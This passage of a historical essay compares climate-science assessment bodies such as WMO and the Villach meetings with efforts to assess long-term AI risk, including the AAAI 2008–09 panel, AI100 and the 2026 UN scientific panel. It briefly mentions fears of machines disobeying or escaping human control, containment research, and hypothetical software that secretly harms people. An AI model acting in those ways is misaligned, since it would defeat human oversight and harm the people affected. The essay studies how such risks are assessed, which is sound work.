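WMO had these things because weather crosses borders. A forecaster in London needs to know every day what is happening over the Atlantic and in neighbouring countries. Every national service depends on observations made by others, which are much less useful if each country measures and reports in its own way. Governments therefore had a reason to pay for common standards and a permanent secretariat whether or not they were worried about the climate. When a British minister defended the country's WMO subscription in 1982, he pointed to the free exchange of weather data.

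AI laboratories had no such need. A laboratory could build a program on its own computer for a problem it chose, and most of the successful programs Lighthill described relied on detailed knowledge of one small area. Lighthill was most impressed by Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about a program that answered questions and obeyed commands concerning blocks on an imaginary table. AI researchers around the world read the thesis and were influenced by it, and they also borrowed one another's programming languages. Journals, visits and a conference every two years were enough for these exchanges.

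Governments could see what they were getting for their WMO subscriptions, because a weather service that lost its neighbours' observations would have issued worse forecasts the next morning. It is harder to say what governments would have got from a world organisation of AI laboratories in 1979. A laboratory in Edinburgh that heard nothing from California for a month might have missed some useful ideas, but its programs would have worked as before.

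Some governments might even have expected to lose by cooperating. Muehlhauser quotes a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that a nation led by a machine of superhuman intelligence would quickly dominate the world, so someone would sooner or later try to build one. Governments that believed this would have been unlikely to share their designs. Probably few did, but they had more ordinary reasons for secrecy, such as military uses and commercial advantage. These reasons can't have been decisive by themselves, because weather also mattered to armies, and the Soviet Union and the United States still exchanged observations and took part in GARP.

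The need for daily data explains why WMO existed much better than it explains the other climate sponsors. ICSU's members were academies and scientific unions, and governments created UNEP out of concern for the environment. UNEP also ran an ozone committee from 1977, although protecting the ozone layer did not require countries to exchange readings daily. Governments could therefore set up an organisation simply to deal with a danger. But they needed some reason to think the danger was real, and climate had an advantage there too.

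### Was there anything to assess?

By 1979 scientists had measured carbon dioxide in the air for two decades and could show that it was rising. They could also estimate, with less certainty, how much doubling its concentration would warm the Earth. Their estimates differed, but because they were estimates of the same quantity, scientists could ask why two models disagreed and check a few years later whether the gap had closed.

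People worried about machine intelligence had nothing like this. Good offered a definition, a chain of reasoning and a rough date, but nobody knew how to measure how close a machine was to designing a better one, or how likely it was to disobey. Chess gave some idea of progress. In 1960 Wiener reported that some of his friends expected master-level programs in 10 to 25 years, and 12 years later Lighthill could say how far the programs still had to go. But chess results measured only skill at chess and gave no indication of danger. The Delphi study of 1973 could only collect opinions.

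An obvious objection is that the lack of institutions resulted mainly from the lack of evidence. Governments don't usually pay for a permanent staff to assess something nobody can observe, and scientists would have had little new to discuss at a second meeting. On this view, a well-funded sponsor would have made hardly any difference to Wiener or Good. Lighthill's findings support this view, since he was a careful outsider who had looked at the best programs in the world and thought them a long way from general intelligence.

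This probably explains a good deal of what happened, though climate institutions also helped to produce the evidence that later justified them. Keeling's carbon dioxide measurements began with money from the International Geophysical Year, which had other priorities. Weather services collected temperature records for their own purposes long before anyone used them to look for greenhouse warming. If governments had waited for proof that carbon dioxide was dangerous before paying for observations, the proof would have come much later.

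A body studying AI would have had less to measure, because a laboratory can't sample "machine intelligence" as Keeling sampled air. But it could have tested parts of the dispute between Wiener and Samuel. Wiener claimed that learning programs come up with strategies their designers don't expect and can't understand in time. Researchers could have recorded how often this happened in existing programs, and whether it became more common as the programs improved. They could also have written down forecasts such as those in Lighthill's letters and checked them every few years. In 1979 such a group would probably have reported little danger for the time being, but it would have had better records for judging the next generation of machines, and a date for doing so.

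## The AAAI panel of 2008–09 and what followed it

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of AAAI, convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, in which AI researchers discussed the long-term dangers of their field. They talked by email and telephone for several months, then met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, on 21 and 22 February 2009. AAAI had barely existed in 1979, but by 2008 it was an established society with regular conferences and had renamed itself the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

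The panel is the closest early counterpart to the Villach meetings, because a recognised scientific body asked experts whether a feared danger was real and what to do about it. According to AAAI, the panel was to consider whether machines might surpass human intelligence and to respond to fears that people could lose control of them. AAAI's description of the task cites Good on the intelligence explosion and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author who had predicted a "singularity", an unstoppable rise of machine intelligence that would transform the world.

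### The members and their groups

The panel had 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. Their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), describes the members as leading AI researchers known for their contributions to theory and practice. It doesn't explain how they were chosen, though Horvitz presumably had a fairly free hand, since he had set up the panel as president. Most members worked in North America, but Margaret Boden came from Britain, Sarit Kraus from Israel and Toru Ishida from Japan. AAAI names 19 of the 25 as attending the Asilomar meeting.

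Three sponsors with different interests chose the participants for the 1985 Villach conference, who included biologists, engineers and government scientists. The AAAI panel consisted almost entirely of people who built or studied AI systems. They knew the technology well, but they were judging the dangers of their own work. The climate scientists at Villach were also assessing research from their own field, but that research was not the source of the carbon dioxide.

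The members formed three groups. David McAllester chaired the group on the pace of progress and the control of machines, Milind Tambe the group on disruptive advances, and David Waltz the group on ethics and law.

Waltz's group considered who should be liable when an autonomous system causes serious harm that nobody foresaw, for example after choosing a medical treatment or a weapon's target. It also discussed machines that appear to care about people but feel nothing. It recommended involving ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, which suggests that the panel had too few of them.

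### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

McAllester's group reviewed earlier writing on an intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman report that the panel was sceptical overall about this idea, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. Members thought that novelists, futurists and the public dwelt on extreme outcomes and overlooked more practical problems. The group suggested telling people how unlikely the extreme outcomes were and why scientists were comfortable about them.

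The interim report gives little of the reasoning behind this comfort, and no probabilities or dates. The closest thing to an argument is a comparison with the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where molecular biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They had recently learned how to modify genes, and some of the research was under a moratorium. Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly for this association, but they saw no such urgency in AI. The field had advanced steadily, and its scientists called the pace somewhat disappointing.

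Slow progress was good evidence that nobody was about to build a superhuman machine in 2009. It was much weaker evidence about Good's question, which was what would happen if researchers ever built a machine as good as they were at designing machines.

Some members wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its versions, so that scientists could estimate how likely and risky each was. This fits poorly with the plan to reassure the public, since it is hard to be confident that something is unlikely before agreeing on what it is. More members supported research into understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, to minimize unexpected outcomes. Wiener had worried about much the same problem in 1960.

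The panel's members discussed malicious software that might learn about people over a long period, reason about them and then secretly cause costly harm. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attacks, but they reported a shared view that researchers should work on defences before any evidence of them appeared. So the lack of evidence cannot fully explain the panel's calm about loss of control. Members must also have found criminals with clever software much easier to imagine than a machine that escaped everyone's control.

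### How much did the members agree?

Horvitz later gave a less settled picture of the panel's views. His December 2016 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), list "differences" over the rise of superintelligence among the longer-term findings. They also list the need to study how to specify and control a system's behaviour, and the relevance of containment.

More people took superintelligence seriously by 2016, which may have affected his memory. But containment had already come up in 2009, when a newspaper story that ran in the Deccan Herald as *Oversmart robots have scientists worried* raised the possibility of doing some research in a high-security laboratory. The story also quoted a panel member, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, who said the February meeting had changed his thinking.

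Both accounts can be right, because a panel can be sceptical "overall" and still have worried members. The chairs wrote the interim report themselves and did not record how many people disagreed, so the report is better evidence of the majority's opinion than of the range of opinions.

### What AAAI could and could not provide

AAAI was a respected sponsor and gave the panel an audience in the field. On 15 July 2009 six members, with Horvitz and Selman as moderators, presented highlights at the IJCAI conference in Pasadena, California. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists the session as one hour long.

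The chairs named no funder. A few months of emails and calls, plus a two-day meeting, would not have cost much, so AAAI or the members' employers could probably have covered the expense. There is no sign of funding for later work.

Nobody seems to have had the job of following up, either. Horvitz and Selman recommended several kinds of research without saying who should commission it, and AAAI provided an email address for comments. Horvitz's presidency ended in 2009. In August of that year, he and Selman wrote that the panel had not yet issued its final report, and it probably never did. A book on the singularity reprinted their summary as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman 2012), and AAAI's page on the panel still offers only the chairs' report and the conference slides.

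AAAI convened another presidential panel fifteen years after Asilomar. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), 24 researchers led by Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, covered 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025. But the panel studied where AI research was heading and was not a scheduled review of the first panel's conclusions.

No government was obliged to receive the 2009 report. Barbara Grosz and Peter Stone, who had both been members of the panel, write in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that Horvitz had intended "a largely field-internal reflection". AAAI had written a policy report for ARPA, the American defence research agency, in 1994, but no agency appears to have asked for one in 2009.

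### The comparison with Villach in 1980

The experts at Villach in 1980 had also given cautious advice, but their sponsors scheduled another assessment for 1985, and UNEP paid for most of the work. A scientist who disagreed with AAAI's panel had no scheduled reassessment to wait for and could only publish a paper or write to the email address.

Better organisation explains only part of the difference. The experts of 1980 had treated the chance of serious harm as a reason for more research. AAAI's panel concluded that the worst outcomes were unlikely, and few sponsors would have funded an expensive programme after that. The Villach experts also gave their successors a range of warming to check, whereas a second AAAI panel could not easily have tested the first panel's general impression of low risk.

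The lack of follow-up probably mattered most for the research the panel wanted. It had asked for clearer definitions of an intelligence explosion and better ways to verify a system's behaviour, which might have given later experts something to test. If AAAI had set aside a small budget and a date for a second meeting, someone would have had to report on the progress of this work.

Vinge thought the singularity didn't need the kind of campaign that climate change had needed. In a comment printed with the 2012 version of the chairs' report, he called it "very different from concerns such as climate change", because talk about it was only partly about avoiding disaster. He expected more and more people to join the effort, mostly for happy reasons. As he expected, AI attracted people without anyone raising an alarm, but most of them came to build or use it, and their interest did not by itself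 ensure that anyone would assess the risks.

### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz himself concluded from the panel that one study could not deal with so many questions. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a memo on the aims of the resulting project, Horvitz (2014) explains that he wanted a long-term programme with an archive that later experts could build on. He thought a university would be the most stable host, so he approached Stanford University early in 2014. Stanford accepted in June, and the project, known as AI100, began that December.

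AI100 has much of what the 2009 panel lacked. GeekWire reports that a gift from Horvitz and his wife, Mary, pays for it, and Horvitz describes it in his slides as endowed "for as long as Stanford exists". A Standing Committee with rotating members recruits a new Study Panel every five years and can order special studies in between. A faculty director oversees the administration. In 2017 the project started the AI Index, which publishes data on AI every year.

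Four members of the AAAI panel, including Horvitz and Grosz, sat on the seven-member Standing Committee that oversaw AI100's first report, and five were among the report's 17 authors, a group Stone chaired. AI100 lists Sheila McIlraith, also on the 2009 panel, as the committee's current chair. Bolin and his colleagues had provided similar continuity between the Villach meetings.

The first report still had to be written in a hurry. Grosz and Stone recall that the committee had expected several years to prepare, but within months it decided that AI was entering daily life too quickly for it to wait. The authors held brainstorming sessions online, drafted the sections in one full day at a conference in February 2016, and published in September. They limited the subject to life in a typical North American city up to 2030, which left out military uses.

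Loss of control was one of 18 topics in Horvitz's memo, but it took up little of this first report. The report found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", and it deliberately gave little weight to views judged too optimistic or pessimistic. That choice was sensible for a report on city life over the next 15 years, but it was a poor way to study an unlikely catastrophe, because the excluded pessimists might have had the arguments that most needed checking.

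AI100 has since become better at comparing one report with the next. Its panels now return to the same standing questions, as Smith (2026) explains in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, her summary of the third report. That report, published in November 2026, answers 12 of these questions and compares the answers with those of 2021. It concludes that risks people once saw as pure science fiction are now emerging. In 2018, Grosz and Stone still described general-purpose AI as science fiction.

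The schedule ensured that a new group of experts would reconsider the old answers whether or not anyone was alarmed that year, but their review could still come late. The 2026 report noted that few people had predicted AI's progress over the previous five years, the whole interval since the last report.

### Did AI100 have a route to governments?

AI100 appears to have no formal route to governments, and no government has to put its reports on an agenda or answer them. In his memo, Horvitz asked the Standing Committee to communicate its findings to "relevant organizations and people". He later listed policymakers as one of four audiences, along with AI researchers, the public and industry.

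Officials have used them anyway. Grosz and Stone write that the first report helped shape a series of workshops sponsored by the White House science office, and the resulting reports. In February 2017 Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak at his announcement of a national AI strategy. These examples come from the project's own leaders and do not show that either government changed a decision, but they do show that a respected report can reach senior people without an official channel, at least when they are already interested.

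| | Villach, 1980 | AAAI panel, 2008–09 | AI100, since 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | WMO, ICSU and UNEP | AAAI | Stanford University |
| Money for later work | Mainly from UNEP | None known | Endowment |
| Work between assessments | Bolin's group, from 1982 | None known | Standing Committee and AI Index |
| Next assessment | Due in 1985 | None scheduled | Every five years |
| Access to governments | Through WMO and UNEP | No formal route | Informal invitations |

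AI100 therefore shows what money and regular reports can achieve without a reporting line. The funding and reports kept the subject under review and let later experts compare their answers with earlier ones. They could not produce anything like the World Meteorological Congress of 1987, where delegates had both the Villach findings and the authority to act on them.

A formal route would probably have made little difference in 2016, however. Governments would have received a report that found no imminent threat and, according to Horvitz's slides, said that attempts to regulate AI in general were misguided. The lack of a formal route matters more for the 2026 report, which described emerging risks and found little international agreement on how to govern AI.

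### International assessment in late 2026

In 2025 the UN General Assembly gave governments a body for this purpose, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes a strictly scientific, non-political mandate to document where scientists agree and disagree, without prescribing policy.

They released that report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The Dialogue gives the panel an audience of governments. The link between the two may still be loose, since the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges the next Dialogue's co-chairs to use the panel's work as a guide.

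Governments disagree about how to support the panel. The Russian news outlet 72News (2026) reported that on 24 November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the subject by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

The International AI Safety Report began outside the UN. Britain commissioned it after hosting an AI safety summit in 2023, and Britain's AI Security Institute has provided its secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs it, also co-chairs the UN panel.
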